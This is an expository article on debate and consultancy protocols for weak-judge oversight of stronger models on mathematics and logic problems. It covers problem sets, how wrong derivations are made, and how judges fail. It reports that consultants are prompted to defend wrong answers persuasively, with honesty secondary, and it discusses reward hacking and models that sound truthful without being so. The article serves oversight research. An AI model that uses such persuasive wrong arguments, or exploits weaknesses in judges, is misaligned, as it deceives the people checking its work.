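# Debate and consultancy judged on mathematics and multi-step reasoning problems

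## Protocols, judges and derivations: the basic setting

Debate and consultancy are procedures for checking the answers of an AI model that is better at a task than its checker. In the basic form of debate, two strong models argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge. In consultancy, one strong model argues for one answer unopposed. The judge, a person or a smaller model, decides which answer is right, or whether a proposed answer is right, and researchers compare the verdict with an answer key. For problems in mathematics or multi-step logic, the judge's main evidence is a derivation, the written steps leading from the problem to an answer.

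The procedures come from a worry about training. Developers shape language models partly through human ratings of their output, which works as long as the raters can tell good output from bad. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, distinguished tasks people can do, tasks they cannot do but can still judge, such as a robot's backflip, and questions whose answers may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to find. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) warn in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that, for questions of the last kind, training on human ratings yields models that sound truthful without necessarily being so. Ordinary users already face a mild form of the problem. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) observe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that language models give people multistep derivations those people could not have produced, and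 that reading a derivation does not by itself show whether to accept its conclusion.

Researchers can't score a judge on questions whose answers are unknown, so they have a weak model judge a strong one on problems with known answers, which the judge never sees. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge, on problems like those of a selective American school competition. The judge solved about 66% of the problems when working alone. The trained model started slightly below that level and passed it after a little training. In the main experiments, the team used the reference answers to measure the outcome but not to train, because a judge is unnecessary where such answers exist. They intend the method for tasks such as open-ended research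 or summarizing very long documents.

This small-scale setup therefore replaces the human judge with a small model and the uncheckable problem with a checkable one. The first substitution is already open to some doubt. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) staged debates about little-known scientific and technological developments. Reading the debates made human judges more accurate but gave weaker language models no comparable gain in most settings. Results from model judges are therefore only indirect evidence about human judges.

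A small problem can illustrate the protocols. A price of $80 rises by 25% and then falls by 25%. What is it now? The right derivation is $80 × 1.25 × 0.75 = $75. The wrong derivation is that the rise and fall cancel, leaving the price at $80. Current models solve this easily, so the reader has to imagine a judge who finds it hard.

### What the judge reads

The baseline is the judge alone, which papers also call direct question answering or the naive judge. In the two-answer form, the judge reads the question and the candidate answers, $75 and $80, and picks one. It has no argument to check, so it must work out the price or guess. Its score measures how accurate it is without help.

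Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a second baseline. The experimenter assigns the consultant an answer to defend, which is wrong half of the time. The judge and consultant take turns, with the judge asking questions and the consultant replying. A consultant defending $75 writes out the two multiplications. A consultant defending $80 might write that 25% of $80 is $20, so the price rises by $20 to $100, and that it then drops by the same 25%, which takes the $20 off again. The addition and subtraction are both correct. To reject this answer, the judge has to ask, unprompted, what the second 25% is a percentage of. The judge may put that question to the consultant, whose job is still to defend $80.

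Michael and colleagues intended consultancy to represent a worst case of training on human ratings, deliberately building in the dishonesty that such training may produce. The even split between consultants arguing for right and wrong answers also sets a floor on the judge's accuracy, since always believing the consultant gives exactly 50%. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, achieved this split by running each question twice, once for each answer.

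In debate, two debaters defend different assigned answers, and the judge reads the whole exchange before choosing. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used three rounds by default. With simultaneous turns, both debaters see only the earlier rounds. If the turns are sequential, the second debater also sees what the opponent has just written and gets the last word. Kenton and colleagues found no significant effect of turn order on the judge's accuracy, although going second could be an unfair advantage. The models also reason in a private section before presenting their arguments, and the judge sees only the arguments. Khan and colleagues kept the total amount of text equal across protocols by allowing 150 words a speech for a debater and 300 for a consultant, partly because model judges tend to favour longer arguments.

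On the price problem, the judge now reads both derivations and an attack on each. The debater for $75 points out that the fall starts from $100, and that 25% of $100 is $25. The debater for $80 repeats that equal percentages cancel. Both accept that the price reached $100, so the first step on which they disagree, the contested step, is the size of the fall. The debaters have found the weak point, so the judge only has to decide whether the fall is 25% of $100 or 25% of $80. This is a smaller task than solving the problem, though a judge can still get it wrong. Irving and colleagues based their proposal on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they treated whether this holds in any particular setting as an empirical question.

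### Who chooses the answer

Assigning answers simplifies the statistics, but it means that a strong model that would answer $75 argues for $80 in half its consultancies, and its case may be weak for that reason alone. In open consultancy, the consultant defends the answer it would choose. Kenton and colleagues added a matching open debate, in which one debater (the protagonist) defends its own choice and the other (the antagonist) argues the opposite side. They took the transcripts from their existing assigned-answer runs, keeping only those in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly.

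Open protocols change which errors the judge sees. On the price problem, a good consultant nearly always argues for $75, and a judge who simply agrees does well. The important runs are the occasional ones in which the strong model itself makes the cancellation mistake. In open consultancy, the judge then reads a wrong derivation with no opposing argument. In open debate, the antagonist has to argue for $75 and may identify the error. The drawback is that whenever the protagonist is right, the antagonist has to attack a sound solution.

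Proposer-critic debate removes that obligation. In the version used in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a proposer model solves the problem. A critic model reads the solution, states whether it agrees, and must keep to that stance in later speeches. The judge then decides whether the solution is right or wrong, rather than choosing between two answers. If the proposer arrives at $80 and the critic objects that the second 25% applies to $100, the judge has one specific claim to test. If the critic misses the mistake and agrees, the judge reads two models supporting a wrong answer, which is arguably worse than reading one.

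The natural comparisons for this design are open consultancy and solution-only judging, in which the judge sees the problem and the proposed solution but no further argument. Elasky and colleagues call the latter "opening-only consultancy". Their "direct question answering" differs from the two-answer baseline described above because the model gets no candidate answers and has to solve the problem itself. Judge-alone scores from their work and from Kenton and colleagues (2024) therefore measure different abilities and are not directly comparable.

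People disagree about whether a critic who may agree with the solver is still a debater. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) extended the design to competition mathematics. A commenter on the post objected that this amounted to a grader with extra scaffolding, and that the adversarial case is the one that matters for oversight. Elasky et al. replied that the format is collaborative by design and that they want to test both kinds under training. The 2026 training experiment with the Gemini models is more adversarial. The solver's reward is the share of the judge's votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the remainder. The critic therefore gains whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one, although one of the two prompts the team tried told it to confirm correct solutions. This seems to me the crux, because rewarding a critic for any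 objection the judge accepts is different from rewarding it only for true objections.

### From quotations to derivations

The first theory of debate and the first experiment differed in how much the judge could see. Irving and colleagues explained the idea with the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a champion program's move is good, but if a second copy of the program replies and the two play to the end, the novice can count the score. The novice sees the whole board throughout. In their experiment, on images of handwritten digits, the judge was a classifier that saw only the few pixels the debaters revealed.

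The next experiments also hid material from the judge, but tested reading comprehension. Carro and colleagues recount that debates of one or two turns did not help human judges. Michael and colleagues then recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, to argue about science-fiction stories that the judge could not read, and debate worked better than consultancy. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, they found no difference between the two. Khan and colleagues found that debate had an advantage with language models as debaters, for both human and model judges.

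These experiments depend on verified quotation, which mathematics lacks. A debater may quote the story, and software marks the quotation for the judge if it matches the text. The mark confirms that the words are in the story but not that they mean the same thing in context, though an opponent who has read the story can quote any passage that changes their meaning. Irving and colleagues had noted that debate needs revealed material that cannot be a lie, since two debaters cannot usefully argue over a coin toss if nobody ever shows the coin.

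In this problem, the judge has every number from the start and can read the whole wrong derivation. Checking the sums with a calculator would not reveal the mistake, because 80 + 20 is 100 and 100 − 20 is 80. The mistake is in the step that turns "falls by 25%" into "falls by $20", which looks like the other steps on the page. If the price of $75 were instead on a receipt that only the debaters had read, one of them would quote the line, the software would confirm the quote, and the judge would not need to check anything else.

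Debaters can have an advantage over the judge through an information gap or a reasoning gap. With an information gap, the debaters have read something that the judge may not read. With a reasoning gap, everyone sees the same problem, but the debaters reason better than the judge. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues argued that hiding a text limits the judge artificially, since superhuman systems will probably differ from people in mathematical and logical reasoning as well as in what they have read. They tested the protocols on nine tasks, including grade-school mathematics and synthetic logic problems. Debate clearly outperformed the judge alone on the tasks with hidden text, but not on the tasks without it.

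The judge alone is a much harder baseline to beat when the gap is in reasoning. The judges in the story experiments started nearly undecided, giving each answer a probability of 45% to 55% in 91% of debates, so almost any true information could help them. A judge that can see the price problem can attempt the multiplication itself. Debate has to improve on that attempt, and a persuasive wrong argument can also lead the judge to abandon a correct answer. Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage on the stories weakens once the judge can see the passage, which suggests that part of the gain came from giving the judge evidence rather than from better checking.

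A reasoning gap is also harder to create than an information gap. An experimenter can create an information gap between two equally capable models by withholding a document from one of them, but a reasoning gap requires two models that differ in ability on the chosen problems, and the difference can be slight. In Elasky and colleagues' pairings, one strong model solved 74% of a set of programming problems and its judge solved 65%, while another strong model solved 63% of a set of visual puzzles and its judge solved 13%. Kenton and colleagues also used the same model as debater and judge on tasks with no hidden text, which left no gap, and they concluded that they could learn little about oversight from this case.

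### Debate without a judge

A separate line of research uses "debate" to mean a method for raising a model's own score. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, had several copies of one model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own, usually with three copies and two rounds. There is no judge, no weaker party and no side to defend, and the copies are supposed to converge. In the paper's example, a treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy first answers 225 gems and another gives the correct total, 595. After reading the other's solution, the first copy changes its answer to 560, and then to 595. On grade-school mathematics the method scored 85%, against 77% for a single copy and 81% for a majority vote.

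Those figures measure how often the group is right, not whether a weaker judge could have told a right answer from a wrong one, so they aren't evidence that debate works for oversight. Later work also questions how much of the gain comes from argument. According to *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), when the critiques carry no useful signal, the group's accuracy depends on majority voting, and further rounds weaken the vote by making the copies' answers more alike. If two copies out of three assume the 25% changes cancel out, the group may well settle on $80. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) attributes the problems with consensus-seeking debate to suppressed disagreements. In debate before a judge, the judge most needs the part of the transcript where the debaters disagree over whether the fall is $20 or $25.

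## Choosing mathematics problems and making wrong solutions

The price problem is too easy for a real experiment. An experimenter needs problems that the judge often gets wrong and the debaters usually get right. A program should also be able to check the answers against a key. If the debaters fail as often as the judge, they can't reliably show where a derivation goes wrong, and the verdict depends on which of two mistaken models argues better.

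The two-answer format makes the first requirement stricter. If a judge can solve a fraction p of the problems and guesses on the rest, it scores p + (1 − p)/2 without help. A judge that solves half the problems therefore starts at 75%, and one that solves 90% starts at 95%, where even a perfect protocol could add only five points. The starting score may be higher, since a judge can sometimes rule out an answer to a problem it can't solve, for instance because the answer gives a fractional number of children. A judge asked to mark a single proposed solution right or wrong can still solve the problem itself, compare results and ignore the derivation.

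### Grade-school problems

GSM8K contains 8,500 grade-school word problems with an answer key but no wrong solutions. To get wrong solutions, Kenton and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Pro write 32 Python programs for each problem and ran them. They used one program whose output matched the key and one whose output did not as the two candidate answers. For the price problem, the right program would multiply 80 by 1.25 and then by 0.75, while the wrong one might add 20 and subtract 20. They sampled 128 questions from this set.

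This method works only if the model writing the programs is sometimes wrong. If each program is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that 32 programs include at least one right and one wrong is 1 − p³² − (1 − p)³². That is about 81% for p = 0.95, 28% for p = 0.99 and 3% for p = 0.999. A much stronger model would therefore produce wrong programs for only a small, unusually hard part of GSM8K.

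The wrong programs came from Gemini 1.0 Pro, but Kenton and colleagues used a stronger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, for most of the debating. A debater assigned the wrong program therefore often had to defend a mistake it would probably not have made itself. Gemini 1.0 Pro was also one of the four judges, and it may have found its own errors more convincing than the other judges did.

An experimenter can instead ask a model for a wrong answer and a proof of it. This produces a wrong derivation in ordinary prose for any problem, even an easy one. But the model invents the mistake on purpose, so it may not be one that anyone would make when trying to solve the problem.

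### Competition problems

Elasky and colleagues left mathematics out of their first experiments, partly because a solution may deserve credit for its final answer but not its reasoning, or the reverse. They added mathematics in June 2026, pooling problems from three sets: IMO-AnswerBench, OlymMATH-Hard and UCMO, the last of which they do not describe. Between 721 and 745 problems remained for each pairing of models. The proposer attempted every problem, and its failed attempts served as the wrong solutions, so nobody had to write any.

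The builders of these sets wanted hard problems that models had not seen in training. *Technical Report on Slow Thinking with LLMs* (2025) introduced OlymMATH, a set of 200 olympiad-level problems collected by hand from printed publications and verified by experts. The problems are split into an easy and a hard half, and all have precise numerical answers. IMO-AnswerBench, from *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), also uses short answers, which an automatic grader scores with 98.9% accuracy.

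Scoring is still harder than it is for grade-school sums, because two correct answers to an olympiad problem can look quite different. *RIMO* (2025) names ambiguous grading as the main limitation of both OlymMATH and Omni-MATH, another olympiad collection, even though OlymMATH requires numerical answers. It therefore reworks 335 International Mathematical Olympiad problems from 1959 to 2023 so that each has a single integer answer. Elasky and colleagues dropped Omni-MATH because its answers were too unreliable, and kept IMO-AnswerBench only after substantially improving its labels.

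Writing new problems avoids some of this but takes far more work. For *AMO-Bench* (2025), mathematicians with competition experience wrote every problem along with a full step-by-step solution, and the problems were then reviewed for quality, originality and difficulty. In a debate experiment, the experimenter can also compare a wrong derivation with the written solution to find the first bad step, a comparison that a final answer alone doesn't allow.

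### Natural mistakes and deliberate ones

Natural mistakes are the most realistic kind, since a judge overseeing a strong model would face the mistakes that model actually makes. But a good model makes few of them. Elasky and colleagues report that their stronger proposers were 55% to 78% accurate. At 78%, a pool of 738 problems yields about 162 wrong solutions. At 95%, it would yield about 37, and an estimate of how often the judge approves a wrong solution (a false acceptance) could be off by 16 percentage points in either direction.

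Natural mistakes can also give the judge cues about which solutions are wrong, without any checking of the mathematics. A wrong program may contain a variable that it never uses. A wrong derivation from a weak model may be clumsily written throughout, in which case a judge that simply prefers good prose will appear to be good at judging mathematics. And because a proposer fails mostly on hard problems, a judge could do fairly well by distrusting any solution that is long or hesitant. Some of these cues can be detected by showing the judge two candidate programs without the problem they answer. If the judge scores better than chance, the programs contain such cues.

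Using related models creates the opposite danger. Elasky and colleagues always drew the critic and judge from the same model family, and they acknowledge that the two may tend to fail in the same places. A judge prone to the same natural mistakes will find them harder to catch than an unrelated judge would.

When a protocol assigns a model a wrong answer, the model has to make deliberate mistakes to defend it. In their prompt for mathematics problems, Kenton and colleagues told consultants that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty". When the assigned answer was wrong in their GSM8K experiments, the judge saw both a wrong program written by the weaker Gemini model and an argument for it written by the stronger one, so a clumsy program could undermine a skilful argument. Even without a program to defend, a model working backwards from a wrong answer has to include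 an unjustified step to reach it, and a judge may notice that step without understanding the problem.

### Mistakes that experts have annotated

With either source, the experimenter usually knows that a solution is wrong but not where. A judge who rejects a wrong solution by objecting to a correct step can therefore still earn credit. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five datasets of long solutions with annotated errors to make such misjudgments measurable.

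The mathematics set, Modified TheoremQA, began with 187 questions for which experts had written detailed solutions. The questions come from a collection that also covers physics, engineering, computer science and finance. The team split each solution into numbered sentences and asked a late-2023 version of GPT-4 to insert an error, identify the step containing it and explain its effect. They reviewed every result by hand, corrected the explanations and discarded questions with unusable errors or too little detail. That left 95 questions, each with a correct and a flawed solution. In four of them, the flawed solution still reached the right answer, so a judge that checked only the final answer would accept it.

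The other four sets show how much specialist labour annotation takes:

- Adversarial MedQA has 319 medical questions chosen so that GPT-4 answered 80% of them wrongly by itself. Two clinicians answered each one and assessed the model's reasoning, spending a median of 29 minutes per question.
- CELS has 452 model-written arguments on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Lawyers, doctors and experienced Lojban speakers reviewed them sentence by sentence.
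- Python650 has 648 programming problems, half with a bug that GPT-4 inserted and tests confirmed. Two programmers examined each solution.
- GPQA Diamond Plus has 191 usable science questions. Twenty validators, 17 of them with doctorates, checked the right solutions and revised the flawed ones.

The errors in GPQA Diamond Plus come closest to being written to deceive. The team asked validators for mistakes subtle enough to fool a non-expert with internet access and a calculator, and the validators rewrote or modified 165 of the 198 drafts.

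Recchia and colleagues then gave models one solution at a time and asked whether it was right and, if not, what the error was. The results on the mathematics set were as follows.

| Model | Right solutions accepted | Flawed solutions rejected | Planted error identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 77% | 99% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68% | 95% | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53% | 94% | 58% |
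| GPT-4o | 71% | 82% | 52% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 85% | 48% |

The gap between the last two columns shows that models can reject a flawed solution without identifying the planted error. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B rejected 85% of the flawed solutions but identified the planted error in only 48%, so it reached the right verdict for some other reason in more than a third of them. Part of the reason is probably that a model that objects to nearly everything will also reject most flawed solutions. The first column shows that these models rejected between a quarter and a half of the sound solutions too, perhaps because the prompt told them to look for subtle errors.

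The measurement is somewhat noisy because another model judged whether each explanation matched the annotation. When the team showed a model both the correct and flawed versions of each solution, its description of the first error matched the annotation 93% of the time, so disagreement about what counts as the first error accounts for only a small part of the gap.

The conference version of *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) added models from spring 2025, including o3 and Claude Opus 4. The best rate of identifying the planted mathematical error rose from 75% to 87%. The best F1 score for telling right solutions from flawed ones rose only from 0.86 to 0.87. This score balances right solutions wrongly rejected against flawed ones wrongly accepted. On the science questions with errors meant to fool non-experts, the best model identified 69% of the errors. This is some evidence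 that deliberate deception makes errors harder to find, although the two sets also differ in subject and difficulty.

Planted errors can also give judges clues about which solution is wrong. In Modified TheoremQA, the right and flawed versions of a solution share most of their wording, which removes many cues from style and difficulty. But each flawed version is a sound solution with one altered step, laid out sentence by sentence, so a judge can look for the sentence that doesn't fit. A model that misunderstands a problem from the start may produce steps that all fit together. Recchia and colleagues concede that inserting flaws is somewhat artificial, and that deceptive models or models trained in debate might make different kinds of errors.

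### How quickly the problems wear out

Kenton and colleagues' grade-school problems were a reasonable choice in 2024, with judges as weak as Gemma 7B. Within a year, *Omni-MATH* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2025) described GSM8K and MATH, a standard set of competition problems, as inadequate for challenging models, citing OpenAI o1's score of 94.8% on MATH. OlymMATH was one benchmark made in response to this problem. *Technical Report on Slow Thinking with LLMs* gave scores on the English version of OlymMATH's hard half for three models from early 2025: 19.5% for DeepSeek-R1, 31.2% for o3-mini and 58.4% for an experimental Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Challenging the Boundaries of Reasoning* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) presented OlymMATH at a conference in July 2026, and its abstract began from the premise that reasoning models had saturated the existing sets.

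Small models have also improved, which matters more here because they are the judges. *UMoE* (2026) reports that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open model with about 30 billion parameters, averaged 81% on six recent problem sets from AIME and HMMT, two American school competitions. Further training brought a model of the same size to about 84%. Elasky and colleagues' larger Qwen judge has 35 billion parameters. A judge that solved 81% of the problems and guessed on the rest would score above 90% in the two-answer format before reading any arguments.

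Errors in the answer key also do more damage when models solve nearly every problem in a set. Suppose a model correctly solves 97% of the problems, 3% of the answers in the key are wrong, and the two kinds of error are unrelated. About half of the solutions that the key marks wrong are then actually right, and a judge loses credit for approving them. Elasky and colleagues abandoned several sets on which their models had reached the highest score that the key's accuracy allowed, including the logic puzzles Knights and Knaves and ZebraLogic.

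They used three pairs of open models for the mathematics pool: Qwen3.5-122B with Qwen3.5-35B as judge, Qwen3.5-35B with Qwen3-4B as judge, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B with gpt-oss-20B as judge. All three judges had plenty of room to improve. When they saw only the problem and the proposed solution, their macro-F1 scores were 0.64, 0.63 and 0.75 respectively. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for right and wrong solutions, so a perfect judge scores 1 and random verdicts score about 0.5.

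Those scores show that the judges needed help, but not whether the debaters could give it. Elasky and colleagues do not report how many of the mathematics problems each model solved alone. On programming problems, the stronger model's solve rate in each of the same three pairs was only 9 to 13 percentage points higher than its judge's.

Choosing a weaker judge is the easy way to widen the gap, but a judge can be too weak to evaluate the arguments. Elasky and colleagues observed that their weakest judges tended to summarize arguments instead of checking them, and made elementary arithmetic mistakes when they did check. Even a correct objection about the second 25% doesn't help a judge that can't multiply reliably. For problem sets that have become too easy for the strongest models, Recchia and colleagues suggest pairing a weak judge with a model of middling ability instead. That preserves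 the gap, but they expect protocols to be more likely to carry over to future systems if they work on problems the best models still get wrong.

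## Generating logical deduction problems of controlled difficulty

Generated logic problems avoid two difficulties of mathematics problems: experts have to locate the mistakes by hand, and stronger models soon solve the whole set. A program can build a proof first and then write the problem around it, so every true step is known in advance. Invented terms stop a model from answering from general knowledge. When the problems become too easy, the experimenter can generate new ones with longer proofs or more irrelevant premises.

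Generated logic problems are much easier to score because the true steps are known, so a program can usually check each step of a solution. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025), a study of how to detect faulty reasoning steps, used a language model to label the steps of GSM8K solutions because a program cannot always check steps written in ordinary prose.

### How PrOntoQA builds a problem

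For their logic task, Kenton and colleagues used PrOntoQA, which Saparov and He (2022) introduced in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*. The generator first creates an ontology, a chain of 3 to 10 categories in which each belongs to the next and some have a property. It then puts a named individual in a random category and moves up the chain. Each step, or hop, applies the same rule: if Max is a zorp and every zorp is a mib, then Max is a mib. After the requested number of hops, the generator writes the ontology as English premises, turns the conclusion into a true-or-false query and writes the proof as a reference derivation.

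A problem with four hops might read:

> Every zorp is a mib. Every mib is a quell. Every quell is a danto. Every danto is not bitter. Every mib is loud. Every sabo is loud. Every sabo is bitter. Max is a zorp. True or false: Max is not bitter.

The answer is "true", because Max is a mib, therefore a quell, therefore a danto, and therefore not bitter. The sabos are a distraction. Saparov and He found that, without such distractors, OpenAI's InstructGPT could answer almost perfectly by checking whether the text called anything "bitter" or "not bitter". They therefore added a sentence giving the opposite property to an unrelated category, as "Every sabo is bitter" does here. (The loud sabos are an extra, needed for a wrong derivation below.)

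Saparov and He varied the number of hops (1, 3 or 5), the order of the premises and the kind of category. Their best model, a 2022 version of GPT-3, did well with one and three hops, but with five it fell to chance when the premises appeared in the reverse order of the proof. When the categories were real ones, such as cats and mammals, its accuracy did not drop between three hops and five, apparently because prior knowledge let it skip steps. The scores are out of date, but a judge that already knows cats are mammals could skip steps in the same way.

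### Two ways to corrupt a derivation

PrOntoQA supplies a correct derivation but no wrong one. Kenton and colleagues made the wrong option by negating statements in the correct derivation, replacing "is" with "is not" and vice versa. Their description doesn't specify whether they negated every statement or only some. The middle column below negates all of them, and the right-hand column shows a more careful corruption.

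| Correct derivation | Every statement negated | One invalid inference |
|---|---|---|
| Max is a zorp. | Max is not a zorp. | Max is a zorp. |
| Every zorp is a mib. Max is a mib. | Every zorp is not a mib. Max is not a mib. | Every zorp is a mib. Max is a mib. |
| Every mib is a quell. Max is a quell. | Every mib is not a quell. Max is not a quell. | Every mib is loud. Max is loud. |
| Every quell is a danto. Max is a danto. | Every quell is not a danto. Max is not a danto. | Every sabo is loud. Max is a sabo. |
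| Every danto is not bitter. Max is not bitter. | Every danto is bitter. Max is bitter. | Every sabo is bitter. Max is bitter. |

A judge can reject the negated version without following any logic, because its first line and every general statement after it contradict stated premises. A text search that counted how many lines of each option appear among the premises would pick the right derivation every time. A judge might not need to read the problem, since "not" appears in seven of the negated option's nine sentences but in only two sentences of the correct option. If the experimenter negates only one or two conclusions, the search becomes less useful, but an altered line may still conflict with the lines around it.

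The version with one invalid inference removes these cues. It copies its premises accurately and has the same length and layout as the correct derivation. Its only error is to infer from "Max is loud" and "sabos are loud" that Max is a sabo. The last step follows validly from that false conclusion. To reject the derivation, the judge has to notice that loud things need not be sabos. This version is also better suited to debate, because the opponent can point to one line and the judge has to reason about it.

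Models' own mistakes can be of either sort. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) describes a derivation by GPT-3.5, written in fluent prose, in which two steps bring in unsupported information and a later one contradicts the premises. A judge who compared the derivation with the premises would find the contradiction but might miss the unsupported steps. In Saparov and He's experiments, the first departure from the reference proof was most often a valid but useless step. On the example problem, a model might conclude that Max is loud, fail to return to the proof, and only later invent a premise to reach a conclusion about whether Max is bitter. An experimenter therefore has to decide in advance whether a judge who objects to the useless step has found the error. The experimenter also has to decide how to treat objections to skipped steps, such as going straight from "Max is a zorp" to "Max is a quell",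 which is sound but incomplete.

### Why the strongest judge got debates wrong

Judges made mistakes even with the negated options. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates in which their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had chosen the wrong answer. Half were on PrOntoQA and half on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead models to repeat common falsehoods.

| Main cause of the failure | PrOntoQA | TruthfulQA |
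|---|---|---|
| Logical error by the judge | 11 | 1 |
| Poor debating by the honest side | 1 | 2 |
| Ambiguous question, read to suit the wrong answer | 0 | 6 |
| Judge drawn to an incomplete part of the question | 0 | 2 |
| Impossible to settle without outside information | 0 | 1 |

On PrOntoQA, the losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the opponent's argument, as debaters are supposed to, but the judge failed to use it. On TruthfulQA, half of the failures came from questions with more than one reasonable reading, which a judge with better logic might also have got wrong. This is a good reason to use formal problems in this kind of research, since failures on them are easier to trace to the judge.

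The sample is small and contains only failures, so it can't show how often naming a flaw helped the judge reach the right answer. Kenton and colleagues also give no count for "often". Gemini 1.5 Pro also did the debating in their main experiments, so the judge that made these errors was as capable as the debaters. Weaker judges may fail differently, for instance by not following the arguments at all.

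### Logic sets that are now too easy

PrOntoQA's short chains suited the models of 2022 to 2024, but harder logic sets have since become too easy as well. ZebraLogic consists of 1,000 grid puzzles in which clues determine facts such as who owns which pet. In Knights and Knaves, the solver works out who always tells the truth and who always lies. Elasky and colleagues found both sets too easy, along with the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. They used its successor, ARC-AGI-2, for their logic experiments. But its evaluation set is a fixed collection of 120 grid puzzles, so an experimenter can't raise the difficulty slightly by lengthening a proof.

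Whether a set is too easy depends on the model and the puzzle size. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) still trains and tests on both ZebraLogic puzzles, in four sizes, and Knights and Knaves puzzles, with two to eight characters. In *SymStep*, Usmanova, Gao and colleagues (2026) report that a model solved none of 35 selected ZebraLogic puzzles, with or without writing out its reasoning. The score rose to 97% when a program checked each deduction for consistency and suggested where to look next. An experimenter could therefore still find a judge for which these puzzles are hard, but the debaters have to be able to solve them.

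### Depth on the label and depth in the proof

A generator can always produce a longer proof, but that doesn't necessarily make the problem harder in the intended way. A generator usually chooses a proof of, say, five steps and labels the problem "depth 5", but the problem may also have a shorter proof, or several proofs that share no step. *Certify What You Plant* (Juran, Kachler and Sileo, 2026) therefore counts mandatory steps, which are those that occur in every possible proof under a stated set of rules.

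The difference can be large. Problems labelled depth 5 have 4.7 mandatory steps on average in ProofWriter, an older set of generated deduction problems, but about two in FLD×2, a set designed for training. No step was mandatory for 71% of the individual ZebraLogic answers that Juran and colleagues examined, so a model can get an answer right while ignoring most of the interactions between clues.

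Even the zorp problem has several minimal proofs if the rules allow a solver to combine "every zorp is a mib" and "every mib is a quell" into "every zorp is a quell", because the premises can then be joined in different orders. Juran and colleagues count 42 minimal proofs for a chain of five implications, and the same method gives 14 for the four hops here. All 14 use the same five premises and take four steps, but no single step appears in every one. Two honest debaters could therefore object to a wrong answer at different points.

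Juran and colleagues built a generator that avoids this by excluding patterns of steps known to allow a shortcut. It succeeded in 99% to 100% of requests for propositional and simple category problems of 20 to 60 steps, and a separate program verifies each problem's list of mandatory steps. However, if solvers may combine general statements, the generator can't produce a long zorp-style chain, because no step in such a chain can be made mandatory.

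They then asked models whether a hypothesis followed from the premises, contradicted them, or could not be decided from them. On problems where the hypothesis followed from or contradicted the premises, accuracy varied with the number of mandatory steps as follows.

| Model | 1–3 steps | 4–7 steps | 8–12 steps | 13 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, low effort | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
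| Gemma-4-31B | 100% | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 90% | 45% | 22% | 13% |
| gpt-oss-120b, low effort | 89% | 40% | 13% | 10% |

This is close to ideal for an oversight experiment, because the experimenter can set the gap in solving ability by changing only the depth. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the debater and gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the gap could range from about 10 percentage points, similar to Elasky and colleagues' programming pairs, to almost 90. The table measures only solving, though, and a model that can't find a 13-step proof may still be able to check one.

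When gpt-oss-120b failed, it nearly always answered that the premises left the question undecided. In every error that Juran and colleagues traced by hand, the supposedly missing premise was in the text. A judge that made this error would tend to reject sound derivations, and a debater could correct it by quoting the premise.

### Varying depth under each protocol

With this much control, an experimenter can generate problems at several depths from the same sentence templates, put one invalid inference at a random position in each wrong derivation, and plot the judge's accuracy against depth for each protocol.

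Keeping the wording fixed is essential, because wording alone can change scores a great deal. Mystery Blocksworld renames everything in a standard set of block-stacking problems without changing their structure. Juran and colleagues cite earlier results in which this renaming reduced the accuracy of models from before OpenAI's o1 from as much as 62.6% to below 5%. They also tested a smaller change, rewriting general statements in FLD×2 from "something that" to "everything that". Accuracy rose by 7 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and 5 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, although both gains were of borderline statistical significance.

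Problem length is harder to control, because keeping the total number of premises constant gives shallow problems more irrelevant ones, while keeping the number of irrelevant premises constant makes deep problems longer. Running both versions would be sensible. On Juran and colleagues' problems, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell with depth even when the total number of premises was fixed, so length did not fully explain the drop.

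To illustrate what the plot might look like, using invented numbers, suppose a judge catches an invalid inference 90% of the time, wrongly objects to a sound one 3% of the time, and makes these errors independently. In solution-only judging, the judge has to check every inference. It accepts a sound four-step derivation with probability 0.97⁴, or 89%, and rejects a flawed one 91% of the time, for an average accuracy of 90%. At 32 steps, it accepts only 0.97³², or 38%, of the sound derivations, and average accuracy drops to 67%. Now suppose an opponent always names one inference, choosing the invalid one if there is one, and the judge checks only that inference. The judge's accuracy is then the average of 90% and 97%, or 93.5%, at any depth.

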